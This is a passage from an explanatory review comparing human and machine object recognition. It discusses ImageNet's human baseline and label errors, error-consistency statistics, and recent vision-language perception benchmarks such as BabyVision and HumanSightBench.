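| Restricted movement in the chamber | The object and the chamber | Often both the range of views and their continuity |
| Training on several views of a scene | The first stage of the network | The training images, the training targets and the processing of pairs |

Less varied training images helped networks in both the skewed training sets and the staged training, although developers usually expect more diverse examples to help a network generalise. With the skewed sets, networks did better when there were more pictures of one object and, for the faces, fewer animals overall. In the staged training, starting with images that lacked fine detail or full colour made networks more robust, even though such images vary less than ordinary ones.

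The shuffled images are also a problem for the rule. Networks trained on them did not learn to group objects by shape, although the images were exactly as diverse as the ordered ones by any measure that ignores order. The viewpoint results mostly support the rule, since transformers needed many different views of the object in the chamber.

These findings fit together if a small training set forces a trade-off. With 250 photographs of dogs, a developer can show a network 250 different dogs or several views of fewer dogs. Showing each dog only once gives the network no direct evidence of how one dog's appearance changes. With millions of photographs, a network can see many dogs and many views of each, and the advantage of repetition may disappear. Ramirez and colleagues suggest that a few familiar objects may help most at the start of learning and more diverse ones later. Their experiment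 used a few thousand images, so it doesn't contradict the finding that much larger collections made models more robust to distortion.

Earlier experience can also reduce the number of new examples a learner needs. In *Immediate generalisation in humans but a generalisation lag in deep neural networks*, Huber, Mast and Wichmann (2024) taught people and networks three categories of invented objects from the same 36 images. The networks, which had already trained on ImageNet, learned about as efficiently as people and sometimes more so, although the analysis included only the 7 of 12 participants who clearly learned the task. People applied what they learned to new images straight away, while the networks improved first on the training images and only later on new ones.

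## How to compare people and machines fairly

A machine's recognition is called "human-level" when it matches the score that particular people got on a particular test. The term leaves out details such as how many people were tested and how long they saw each image. The field's best-known human score, for ImageNet, came from a single person. In the experiments described so far, viewing times ranged from 40 milliseconds to as long as people liked, and with only 40 milliseconds, people lost their lead over machines on objects in unusual poses.

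### One annotator and a list of 1,000 categories

*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky and colleagues, 2014) measured how well people do on ImageNet. Annotators used a web page that showed a picture beside the full list of 1,000 categories, with 13 example pictures per category. They chose five categories for each picture, and the answer counted as correct if one of them matched the picture's label. The share of pictures missed under this rule is the top-5 error. Untrained people found the task extremely hard, mostly because they didn't know that the right category was on the list, so the researchers relied on two people who had practised.

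The first annotator practised on 500 pictures, labelled 1,500 others and got 5.1% wrong. The second practised on only 100, labelled 258 and got 12.0% wrong. GoogLeNet, the network that won the 2014 competition, got 6.8% of the first annotator's pictures wrong and 5.8% of the second's, so it did worse than the first annotator and better than the second. The annotators took about a minute per picture on average, and several minutes for some dogs, birds and monkeys.

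Other researchers then treated 5.1% as the human error rate. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) reported the first network to beat it, with an error rate of 4.94%, but added that this didn't show that machines are better at recognising objects in general. Even on ImageNet, the difference is too small to mean much, because an error rate of 5.1% measured on 1,500 pictures has a margin of error of about 1.1 percentage points.

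Most of the first annotator's mistakes also came from not knowing the categories well enough, rather than from failing to see the object. According to Russakovsky and colleagues, 37% were confusions between similar categories, such as breeds of dog, and 24% happened because the annotator didn't think of the right category. None happened because an object was small or thin, which caused 21% of GoogLeNet's mistakes. The human score on ImageNet therefore partly measures how well someone knows dog breeds and the list of categories.

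The 2014 team also estimated that about 0.3% of the labels were wrong, after inspecting the pictures that the first annotator or GoogLeNet had missed. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) had seven trained annotators relabel all 50,000 pictures in ImageNet's validation set, which is separate from the test pictures used in 2014. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. In 8.3% of the pictures, the annotators found a different category from the list, and in 3.8% they found no listed category.

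A third of the pictures showed objects from more than one category, so a person can name something that is plainly there and still be marked wrong. Earlier relabelling projects put that share between 11% and 22%, so the figure depends on how readily annotators include small or inconspicuous objects.

Correcting the labels raises some models' scores much more than others'. The accuracy of GPT-5.4, a vision-language model, rose from 72.5% to 77.6%, while EVA-02, an image network trained on ImageNet's labels, stayed at about 91%. Models trained on ImageNet can learn its labellers' habits, including their mistakes. The new labels may also be biased, because the annotators could look at models' suggestions while they worked.

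Wrong labels are even more common in tests built from pictures that models fail on, because a model can fail when the label is wrong as well as when the picture is hard. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that about 36% of the pictures in one such test, ImageNet-Hard, have a wrong label.

### Performance and competence

A score measures performance, which is what an observer does on a test, but researchers often want to know about competence, the ability behind it. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, borrows this distinction from linguistics and developmental psychology. Babies drop their toys, for example, probably because their hands are clumsy and not because they don't know that things fall. They stare longer at an object that seems to float than at one that rests on a surface, which suggests that they do know.

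Removing an obstacle can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees can't produce the sounds of English, so researchers tried to teach one, Nim Chimpsky, American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but not the grammar, so his vocal tract was not his only obstacle to using language.

Firestone suggests three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fairer: give machines human limits, give people machine limits, or adapt the task to each. One example of the first is work on adversarial pictures, which contain tiny changes that can fool a network but that people often miss. Researchers put a model of the human retina in front of the networks. The changes then needed to make the networks label a cat as a dog also made the cat look like a dog to people who saw it briefly.

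Adapting the task can reverse a result. In 2016 Shimon Ullman and colleagues looked for the smallest piece of a picture that people could still recognise. Cropping or blurring that piece slightly more made recognition drop sharply. The size of this drop is called the "recognition gap". If 90% of people recognise one piece and 20% recognise the next smaller one, the gap is 0.7. The average gap was 0.71 for people but only 0.14 for machines, which seemed to show that people depend on precise features and machines don't.

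However, Ullman's team selected the pieces by testing people. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020), in *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, selected pieces by testing a network instead, and the network's gap was 0.99. An observer is likely to show a sharp drop on pieces chosen at the point where that observer starts to fail, so neither set is a neutral test for comparing people with networks.

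Firestone thought that at least one difference between people and machines was more fundamental. Convolutional networks had failed to learn to tell whether two shapes were the same or different, and neither the answer options nor the sharpness of human vision could explain the failure. But those networks had at most six layers. Funke and colleagues took a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet and gave it 28,000 examples of each problem, and it reached high accuracy on every problem. With only 1,000 examples, it still did worse on same-or-different problems than on spatial ones. People come to the experiment with a lifetime of practice, and they might show the same gap if they had to learn both kinds of problem from scratch.

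### Five checks and five test conditions

Funke and colleagues recommend that researchers:

1. isolate the one property they want to study;
2. match the test conditions for people and machines;
3. not assume that a method is necessary because it is sufficient;
4. test whether the result holds for other kinds of pictures;
5. watch for the assumption that machines solve a task as people would.

In one test, people and a ResNet-50 had to decide whether a drawing contained a closed outline. People got 88% right and the network got 99.95%. People do this partly by following the whole line. The network may have used a different method, since its accuracy fell to about chance when the researchers changed the width or colour of the lines. Another network, which could use only patches of 33 × 33 pixels, still got almost 90% right without following the whole line, because short loose ends showed which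 outlines were open.

Matching conditions is difficult because many details can favour one side. Three experiments at the University of Plymouth, reported in *The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition*, show this with everyday objects from ObjectNet and the image-and-text model CoCa:

- **Viewing time:** When people saw a picture for 50 milliseconds and typed a name, they got 71% right, about the same as CoCa's 70%. With unlimited time, they got 94%.
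- **Answer options:** When people chose from nine names instead, again after 50 milliseconds, they got 86% right, but CoCa did better still. A short list helps both sides, and here it turned a tie into a win for the machine.
- **Instructions:** The researchers asked people to name the object that stood out, although only the labelled object counted. Showing the object without its surroundings raised people's accuracy at 50 milliseconds from 71% to 83% and CoCa's from 70% to 75%. Part of that gain may come from less clutter, and part from knowing which object to name.
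- **Practice:** In the experiments with answer lists, the researchers gave every model except CoCa extra training on the listed categories. Gokcek Kul, whose 2025 thesis describes the same experiments, argues that such training may exaggerate what machines can do relative to people. Practice matters for people as well, as the two ImageNet annotators suggest.
- **Image resolution:** Unlike a person, a network gets every part of a picture equally sharp. This can help a network when small details identify the object, and hurt it when someone has tampered with those details.

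The choice of pictures also affects the comparison. For the typing experiment, the researchers used only pictures that eight volunteers had all named correctly, which favours people. They also included plates, vases and baskets because convolutional networks did badly on them.

### Measuring whether mistakes overlap

Error consistency, the measure of how far two observers' mistakes overlap, is a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

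κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Here two observers agree on a picture if both are right or both are wrong, even if their wrong answers differ. Expected agreement is how often they would agree, given their accuracies, if their mistakes were unrelated.

Suppose two observers each get 80 of 100 pictures right. If their mistakes are unrelated, we expect both to be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the pictures and both to be wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, for an expected agreement of 0.68. If they are actually both right on 72 pictures and both wrong on 12, their observed agreement is 0.84, so κ = (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. A κ of 0 means their mistakes overlap no more than chance would produce, and a κ of 1 means they fail on exactly the same pictures.

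Kappa becomes unstable when observers are almost always right. If each gets 99 of 100 pictures right, expected agreement is 0.9802. If both miss the same picture, κ is 1, which means perfect consistency. If they miss different pictures, observed agreement is 0.98 and κ is −0.01, which means no consistency beyond chance.

The two ImageNet annotators both labelled 204 pictures. Both were right on 174 and both were wrong on five, which gives a κ of 0.23. Russakovsky and colleagues considered two of those five to be mislabelled, and without them κ falls to 0.14. Between the first annotator and GoogLeNet, κ was 0.30 on 1,500 pictures. But with only 204 pictures, the κ between the two people could be off by almost 0.3 either way, so the comparison doesn't show that the first annotator's mistakes were more like the network's than like the other person's. The values of about 0 to 0.4 between people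 and models on LAION-C are more informative, since people got about half of those pictures wrong.

### Ordering pictures by how hard people find them

Comparing mistakes requires pictures that are hard enough to cause mistakes but not so hard that everyone guesses. In 2023 David Mayo and colleagues proposed measuring a picture's difficulty by its minimum viewing time, the shortest exposure at which people reliably recognise it. They found that common benchmarks are skewed towards pictures that people recognise quickly.

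Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, measure difficulty by people's accuracy instead. They used 14 of the 17 picture sets from the 2021 comparison and gave each strength of each distortion a score:

Δ = (*l*_distorted − *l*_undistorted) / *s*_undistorted

Each *l* is the average of ln(*a* / (1 − *a*)) across participants, where *a* is a participant's accuracy. This formula stretches differences near 0% and 100%. *s* is the standard deviation for undistorted pictures. In their data, *l* for undistorted pictures was 2.14 (about 89% accuracy) and *s* was 0.28. If everyone's accuracy fell to 70% under some distortion, *l* would be 0.85 and the score would be (0.85 − 2.14) / 0.28, or about −4.6.

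These scores let researchers compare distortions that look nothing alike. For example, people found a certain amount of blur about as hard as a certain amount of smearing. A statistical method sorted the distortions into four groups: about as easy as normal pictures, moderately hard, very hard, and so hard that people were guessing. Xu and colleagues call the two middle groups near and far out-of-distribution, based on how hard they are for people rather than on any training set.

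They tested 31 models from three families. For each model, they averaged two measures of its agreement with people, error consistency and misclassification agreement. Misclassification agreement measures how often two observers give the same wrong answer to pictures they both get wrong, corrected for chance. They then divided each model's average by the same average for pairs of people.

Convolutional networks' mistakes were more human-like than those of vision transformers on moderately hard pictures, but less human-like on very hard ones. A ranking that mixes easy and hard distortions would hide this reversal. Models trained on images and text together, such as CLIP, were at or near the top at both levels of difficulty, but no model agreed with people nearly as closely as people agreed with each other.

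The result doesn't show that the networks' design caused the pattern. The models that learned from text had different training data from the rest, and Xu and colleagues leave open how much of the pattern comes from training. They also counted EfficientNet, a convolutional network, among the vision transformers. Pictures that are equally hard for people may not be equally hard for two models. A network that can only guess at heavily blurred pictures will have an error consistency near zero with anyone, whatever features it uses.

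### Mistakes that go one way

Error consistency does not measure which wrong answers observers give. Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026), in *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry*, studied one-way confusions, where, for example, an observer mistakes cats for dogs more often than dogs for cats. They used answers from the 2018 experiments on distorted pictures, including about 83,000 human trials.

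If an observer labels 10% of cat pictures as dogs and 4% of dog pictures as cats, the difference for that pair is 0.06. The 16 categories form 120 pairs. Caglar and colleagues call the share of pairs with any difference the breadth, and the average difference among those pairs the strength. People had a breadth of 0.712 and a strength of 0.042, compared with 0.535 and 0.141 for the networks. People's mistakes leaned slightly one way for many pairs, while the networks' mistakes leaned heavily one way for fewer pairs, with many pictures ending up in the same few categories.

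Strength is a more dependable measure than breadth. Even a tiny difference counts towards breadth, so breadth grows with the number of trials and was lower for single participants than for the group. But every participant's strength was between 0.024 and 0.043, far below the 0.121 to 0.154 of the standard networks and the networks trained from scratch on distorted pictures.

Training on one distortion lowered strength to 0.030, and training on a mixture of noise types lowered it to 0.025. Both values are slightly below the human average, but breadth was still only 0.503 and 0.583, respectively. CLIP and the other models that seem most human-like by error consistency also differed clearly from people on one-way confusions. A model can therefore fail on many of the same pictures as people and still give different wrong answers.

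### Whether similar mistakes matter

If a person and a machine are equally accurate, it can help if they make different mistakes. In the 2014 test, the first annotator got 5.1% of the pictures wrong and GoogLeNet 6.8%, but both were wrong on only 2.0%. Someone who always knew which of the two to trust would have made fewer than half as many mistakes as the annotator alone. Darvishi Bayazi, Arefin and colleagues (2024) similarly suggest in *When Machines Outshine Humans in Object Recognition, Benchmarking Dilemma* that newer models that beat people on some noisy pictures could complement people in difficult conditions.

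Xu and colleagues see human-like mistakes as a reason to trust a machine, because people can predict them more easily. A driver expects a car's camera to make mistakes in fog, but not to misread a clear sign. This is plausible, but they measured only the mistakes and didn't test whether people could predict them. Caglar and colleagues looked for a link between one-way confusions and how well a system keeps categories apart as it makes more errors. In the real data, differences in accuracy explained most of the link. The clearest evidence of an effect separate from accuracy came from simulations.

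Scientists who use neural networks to explain human vision care about a network's mistakes even when it is as accurate as people, because the mistakes can show that it works differently. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues argued in 2023 that models can predict people's responses to large collections of pictures for the wrong reasons. They wanted more experiments that change one factor at a time, and noted that networks fail to reproduce many findings from such experiments. Tal Golan and colleagues replied that neural networks are a way to express many different hypotheses, so the failure of some networks doesn't rule out others.

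Firestone's distinction is a reason not to read too much into odd mistakes. Some networks confidently label meaningless patterns as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. People would never say that unprompted, but the networks have to pick a label from their list. When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from such labels too, their choices matched the networks' more often than expected by chance. Buckner (2019), in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, adds that critics often judge machines against an inflated idea of what people can do.

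*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) disputed the labelling result. How much people agree with the networks depends heavily on which patterns and labels the experimenter picks. The paper's reviewers pointed out that agreement was still above chance in its own reanalysis. People and networks therefore do overlap somewhat, but above-chance agreement on a short list of labels is weak evidence that they see the patterns in the same way.

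## What current perception tests measure

In most of the experiments described so far, people and models had to name an object. People also use their eyes to count things, follow a cable through a tangle, tell a shape from its mirror image and picture the far side of a pile of boxes. Vision-language models can answer questions about all of these, and several teams have built benchmarks from questions that people find easy.

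Harder questions have turned out to be a poor test of sight. *Baby Vision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro scored 92.8% on MMMU, a collection of college-level questions about pictures, but that models had reached 42.9% without the pictures. A correct answer on such a test can come from knowledge, reasoning or the wording of the question. A task such as following a line to its end requires little besides sight, so a wrong answer is more likely to be a visual mistake.

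### Puzzles for young children

BabyVision has 388 questions, each about a different picture. Chen and colleagues picked about 100 examples from textbooks for children under 12 and from tests of visual development, then searched the web for similar pictures. They left out pictures with a lot of text and pictures that required cultural knowledge. Two experts had to agree on each answer and the reasoning behind it.

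Sixteen adults with university degrees answered all the questions. The table compares their percentage accuracy with that of the two best models, averaged over three runs.

| Kind of task | Questions | Example | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine detail | 163 | Find the matching shadow | 92.3 | 53.7 | 27.3 |
| Tracking | 83 | Follow a line through crossings | 94.6 | 43.4 | 34.9 |
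| Space | 91 | Count the blocks in a pile | 94.7 | 46.2 | 35.2 |
| Patterns | 51 | Continue a series of figures | 97.8 | 53.9 | 54.9 |
| All | 388 | | 94.1 | 49.7 | 34.4 |

Chen and colleagues list Gemini's scores for fine detail and space the other way round, but its overall score and individual task results fit only the order shown here. The other models did worse; Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14.2%. The adults got all the block-counting questions right, while no model got more than 20.5% right.

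Twenty children at each of four ages, all from one school, took a much shorter test, with 45 minutes to answer 20 of the questions. Gemini 3 Pro did better than the average three-year-old but scored about 20 percentage points, or four questions, below the six-year-olds. Chen and colleagues say that even three-year-olds can solve such tasks effortlessly, which is hard to reconcile with their scoring below the best model.

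The researchers suspect that models lose fine differences in shape when they turn a picture into words. To let models answer without words, they asked three image generators to draw the solutions to 280 questions, for example by tracing a path through a maze. The best generator got 18.3% right, and none solved a maze. Drawing the answers didn't remove the difficulty, but this doesn't refute the researchers' idea, because the generators are different systems from the models in the table.

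BabyVision scores have risen since January 2026, partly because of changes in how models receive the pictures. *ResVision* (November 2026) gives results for four models, which average about 44%, weighted by the number of questions, when the models answered directly and 72% with a new method of resizing and inspecting the pictures. Accuracy rose from 42% to 78% on fine detail, but only from 40% to 51% on tracking. The low scores therefore come partly from how the models receive the pictures, while their difficulty with following lines seems harder to fix.

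### Filling in a missing piece

When an object is partly hidden behind another, people usually have a good idea of what the hidden part looks like. *VisRes Bench* (Malagurski Törtei, Dahou et al., 2025) tests this ability by covering part of a photograph and offering four ways to complete it. In one version, the covered part is a square 80 pixels wide, and a program picks the three most similar of 64 other squares from the same photograph as wrong answers. Some pictures are also blurry, rotated or reduced to edges. In another version, black squares cover 50% or 80% of a street scene, and the wrong answers are slightly misaligned scenes.

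Five people got about 91% right on average. The best model, Gemini 2.5, got 33.3%, and GPT-5 got 31.1%, compared with 25% for guessing. Gemini got its best score, 57%, on pictures with half of the scene covered, but people got 96% of those right.

Image size again accounts for part of the gap. In a separate experiment, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 45.2% with pictures 512 pixels wide to 56.5% with pictures 2,048 pixels wide. However, its accuracy in the main results was only 31.1%, also with pictures 512 pixels wide, so it is unclear how far GPT-5 falls short. Training a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, on 100,000 images for each task raised its accuracy from 24.5% to 43.7%, which was not enough to close the gap.

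VisRes also includes puzzles that combine sight and reasoning. Eight pictures fill a three-by-three grid with one empty cell, and the model has to find the rule and choose the missing picture. On puzzles with one rule, GPT-5 scored 49.8% from pictures and 85.0% from written descriptions of each cell. It could usually apply the rules, so most of its errors on the pictures seem to come from extracting the information.

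Small visual errors can greatly lower scores on such puzzles. GPT-5 picked the right number of objects in a single cell 94.2% of the time. If its errors in different cells are independent, it will count all eight cells correctly only about 62% of the time (0.942⁸). It picked the right direction for an object in a single cell only 49.6% of the time, so puzzles about direction would be hard for it even if it reasoned perfectly. A low score on a puzzle can come from a serious weakness or from several small errors that add up.

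### Easy for people and hard for models

A benchmark from November 2026 combines many more visual abilities. Su, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HumanSightBench*, collected 2,876 short-answer questions in seven categories. Every question had to pass five checks:

1. Annotators agree on what the question asks and how to write the answer.
2. It has only one correct answer.
3. The picture alone is enough to justify that answer.
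4. Three adults, working separately, all give the correct answer. They have 60 seconds and may zoom in.
5. Nobody can work out the answer from the question without the picture.

After these checks, Su and colleagues removed questions that models could already answer. They gave eight models three attempts at each remaining question. The score, called pass@3, is the share of questions that a model answered correctly at least once. Another language model judged whether the answers were correct.

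| Model | All | Grounding (mostly counting) | Objects, actions and colours | Fine detail | Tracking | Space | Reading text | Shapes and charts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Number of questions* | *2,876* | *164* | *201* | *181* | *118* | *172* | *1,318* | *722* |
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.6 | 31.7 | 66.7 | 83.4 | 66.9 | 65.1 | 58.0 | 82.5 |
| Qwen-3.8-Max | 63.9 | 31.1 | 70.1 | 61.9 | 57.6 | 64.5 | 62.7 | 73.1 |
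| Seed-Evolving | 58.4 | 31.1 | 54.7 | 67.4 | 53.4 | 60.5 | 54.6 | 70.8 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 46.2 | 19.5 | 41.8 | 40.9 | 44.1 | 55.2 | 42.8 | 59.4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 42.2 | 17.7 | 36.3 | 32.6 | 32.2 | 44.8 | 47.0 | 44.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.2 | 11.6 | 38.3 | 46.4 | 29.7 | 33.1 | 28.8 | 57.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 32.4 | 15.2 | 31.3 | 19.3 | 21.2 | 26.2 | 39.2 | 30.9 |
| GLM-4.6V | 24.0 | 13.4 | 26.4 | 13.8 | 19.5 | 27.9 | 26.7 | 23.1 |

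GPT-6 Astra scored 28 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Astra solved 84% of the line-tracing questions but only 27.5% (36 of 131) of the counting questions, and no other model did better on counting. In an earlier round of tests, 62% of the counting questions were not solved by any of the eight models.

One counting question asks how many rings in a picture have exactly the same colour as a marked one. The answer is 106. GPT-6 Astra answered 56, 78 and 121, and answers from four models ranged from 16 to 171. Oddly, the question passed the checks, although the rules told reviewers to flag questions that require extensive counting. A person would have to find and count almost two rings a second to finish in a minute, so at least some of the counting questions may be hard for people too.

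Another question requires reading the text in a jagged speech bubble, which is "cirto". Four models, including GPT-6 Astra, answered "grito", Spanish for "shout", in all three attempts. A reader would expect that word in such a bubble, much as a viewer expects a loaf on a kitchen worktop. Correcting a likely misspelling is useful in ordinary reading, but the correct answer here was the text as printed.

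Expectation can't explain every failure. The same four models labeled a picture of a panda hidden in zigzag stripes as a cat, a tiger or a fox. Su and colleagues think the models relied on local details such as the ears and stripes, and missed the overall outline. They chose these examples to illustrate kinds of error and did not measure how common each kind is.

### What 65.6% means

A pass@3 score is always at least as high as the average accuracy of a single attempt. If a model has the same chance *p* of answering each question, and its three attempts are independent, then

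pass@3 = 1 − (1 − *p*)³

A score of 65.6% then means that *p* is about 30%. At the other extreme, the model could always get the same 65.6% of the questions right and the rest wrong, in which case its accuracy on a single attempt would also be 65.6%. If some questions are easier for it than others, its true single-attempt accuracy lies between these two figures. The examples show both patterns, since GPT-6 Astra gave three different counts of the rings but misread "cirto" the same way every time.

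The human reviewers faced a stricter standard, because a question passed only if all three got it right. If a model also had to be right on all three attempts, GPT-6 Astra would score between about 3% and 65.6%, again assuming independent attempts. BabyVision's 49.7% is an average over single attempts, and the same model's pass@3 could be as high as 87%, so the two benchmarks' headline scores can't show which is harder.

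HumanSightBench has no overall human score. Each question had to be answered correctly by three reviewers, but people in general could still score below 100%. Suppose each person has an 80% chance of answering a certain kind of question correctly. All three reviewers will be right 0.8³, or 51%, of the time, so about half of these questions will pass. A new group of people would still get a fifth of the passing questions wrong. Measuring how far models trail people would require testing new participants under stated conditions.

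Removing questions that models can answer lowers their scores. Suppose a model answers 950 of 1,000 easy questions correctly. If the testers remove 900 of those 950, the model gets 50 of the remaining 100 right, and its score falls from 95% to 50% even though its ability to recognize objects hasn't changed. The reduced set is useful for finding weaknesses, but the score no longer shows how often the model fails at easy visual tasks.

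This kind of selection can also distort rankings. Suppose two models each solve 950 of the 1,000 questions and their mistakes are unrelated. If the testers drop every question that one of them solved, that model scores 0% on the remaining 50, while the other scores about 95%. Su and colleagues don't say which models they used for screening, where they set the threshold or how many questions they removed, and they acknowledge that the effect on the rankings is unknown. If they screened with GPT-5.6 Sol or a model with similar weaknesses, part of Sol's 28-point gap to GPT-6 Astra comes from the selection.

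Reading text makes up 46% of the benchmark, and shapes and charts make up another 25%, so the scores mostly reflect how well models read these. Someone who sees well but never learned to read would fail nearly half of the test. The imbalance doesn't explain the scores, though, because giving the seven categories equal weight only lowers GPT-6 Astra's score from 65.6% to 64.9% and leaves the eight models in the same order.

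### Answering without looking closely

The fifth check in HumanSightBench guards against questions that a model can answer without the picture. For other questions, a model may need the picture, but very little of it. *Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studied this in seven vision-language models with freely available weights, mainly using POPE, the benchmark of questions about whether a named object is in a picture.

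On POPE, the models got 94% to 98% right with the full picture and 50% to 57% with no picture, where guessing would give 50%, so they do need the picture. But they still got 85% to 89% right with half of it blacked out, and 76% to 81% with three quarters blacked out. A quarter of a picture often shows what kind of place it is, which may be enough to guess whether there is a chair in it. The study didn't test people, who might do just as well. These results are better evidence that POPE rarely requires close looking than that the models are incapable of it.

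Removing only the object is more informative. When Lan and colleagues blacked out an object's exact shape, the models still answered that it was there 67% to 94% of the time. However, a black patch in the shape of a baseball glove is still recognisable as a glove. When the whole rectangle around the object was covered, which also hides its outline, the models answered yes 44% to 84% of the time.

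The researchers also used an image generator to replace the object with an unrelated one, so that the correct answer changed from yes to no. Six of the models were tested on these edited pictures, and they still answered yes 27% to 63% of the time. Their answers therefore depended partly on the rest of the scene, as in the tests with unexpected objects. Because the original and edited pictures have opposite correct answers, a model can't do well on both by relying on the scene alone.

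The models were also poor at recognising when they had too little information. When they received no picture and could answer "unknown", six of the seven almost never chose that answer. Two of them chose it about 80% of the time when the picture was mostly noise, so they could use the option in some cases. A benchmark that only counts correct answers rewards guessing and can't reveal this problem.

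### Failing to see, know or decide

Some questions require knowledge as well as sight. To say where a moth in a photograph comes from, a model has to recognise the species and know where it lives. Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, tried to separate these steps in four fairly small vision-language models, using questions about celebrities, landmarks, logos, paintings, plants and animals. For each question, they did the following:

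1. They asked the model whether the picture showed the correct person, place or species, and then asked the same about three wrong ones of the same type. The model had to answer all four questions correctly to count as recognising it.
2. If it passed, they checked its answer to the original question, such as "What area is this insect native to?"
3. If that answer was wrong, they asked again and included the name. A correct answer now meant that the model knew the fact but hadn't retrieved it from the picture. A wrong answer meant that the fact itself was probably missing.

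The table shows how often each outcome occurred, as a percentage of all questions. The ranges cover the four models.

| Outcome | Plants and animals | Celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings |
|---|---|---|
| Didn't recognise the subject | 6.4–26.4 | 9.2–22.7 |
| Recognised it, but needed its name to recall the fact | 13.0–21.3 | 14.4–21.0 |
| Recognised it, but didn't know the fact | 50.7–63.8 | 36.8–37.7 |

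The best model answered only 20.8% of the questions about plants and animals correctly, and 34.9% of the others. Most of the errors occurred after the model had passed the recognition check, so the models mostly lack factual knowledge rather than the ability to recognize what they are shown. The final scores alone don't separate these two causes.

The recognition check may be too easy, however. The wrong names were random, so a model could reject another insect's name without being able to tell the moth from a close relative. A model that recognises the species only roughly might pass the check, get the fact wrong and be counted as lacking knowledge. Vo and colleagues also removed every question that any of the four models could answer without the picture, which probably excluded many easy facts and made missing knowledge look more common.

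Models can also make mistakes after seeing everything they need. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Enough*, asked five models questions such as "What color is the car?" about photographs with several cars. The models should have listed the possibilities or asked which car was meant, but they gave a single answer at least 95.8% of the time. Asking them to list the candidates first helped, but four of the five still gave a single answer between 49% and 85% of the time.

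Marking the candidates in the picture made little difference for four of the models. When the researchers also told them to inspect the candidates, judge whether only one fitted and then decide, all four handled at least 87% of the questions correctly. The mistake may have more to do with conversation than perception, since a person might also name the colour of the most prominent car, assuming the questioner meant that one.

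HumanSightBench avoids much of this ambiguity by requiring clear questions and excluding specialised knowledge. But Su and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong answer can still come from reasoning, the answer format or the model that judges the answers. Asking about single steps, as VisRes does with individual cells, shows more directly where a mistake happened.

### What a general test would have to sample

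A test score can stand for a wider ability if the questions fairly sample that ability. None of these benchmarks was designed to fairly sample everything people do with their eyes. BabyVision uses puzzles from children's books and similar pictures online, VisRes uses completion tasks and grids, and HumanSightBench uses questions that three people could answer and some unnamed models could not. A high score on any of them would be good evidence about those tasks. A low score on HumanSightBench is weaker evidence about perception in general, because the benchmark selected questions that models fail.

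One way to avoid this bias is to choose tasks without considering how models perform. *BabyVLM-V2* adapts all the vision-related measures in the NIH Baby Toolbox, a set of tests for young children, into ten tasks that cover spatial reasoning, memory and vocabulary. Psychologists chose these abilities to track children's development, so the choice didn't depend on what models find hard. But a small model trained from scratch beat GPT-4o on some of the tasks, which suggests that models can do well on a fixed list of tasks without broad visual ability. A general test would also need tasks that developers haven't trained their models for.

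Testers could also draw questions from everyday life by picking random moments from head-camera video and asking about whatever the wearer needed to see, such as whether a cup was full or a car was slowing down. This would show how common each visual task is, which a list of categories can't do. It would also include movement, whereas BabyVision and HumanSightBench give the observer one still picture per question. Rare but important tasks, such as noticing a child behind a parked car, would need extra questions, because a random sample would contain few of them.

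The results would also have to show each ability separately. GPT-6 Astra's overall score of 65.6% includes 83.4% on fine detail and 27.5% on counting, and a model that is excellent at everything except counting does not have general perception as people do. Reporting the lowest score alongside the average would reveal such gaps, provided each ability has enough questions. Some abilities in HumanSightBench have only ten, so a single answer changes the score for that ability by ten percentage points.

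The same problem arises when vision is one part of a broader measure. *A Definition of AGI* (Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, October 2025) defines artificial general intelligence as matching the range and level of a well-educated adult's mental abilities. It divides these into ten areas, each worth 10% of the total score. One is visual processing, which includes creating images as well as perceiving and reasoning about them. A system with no vision could still score 90%.
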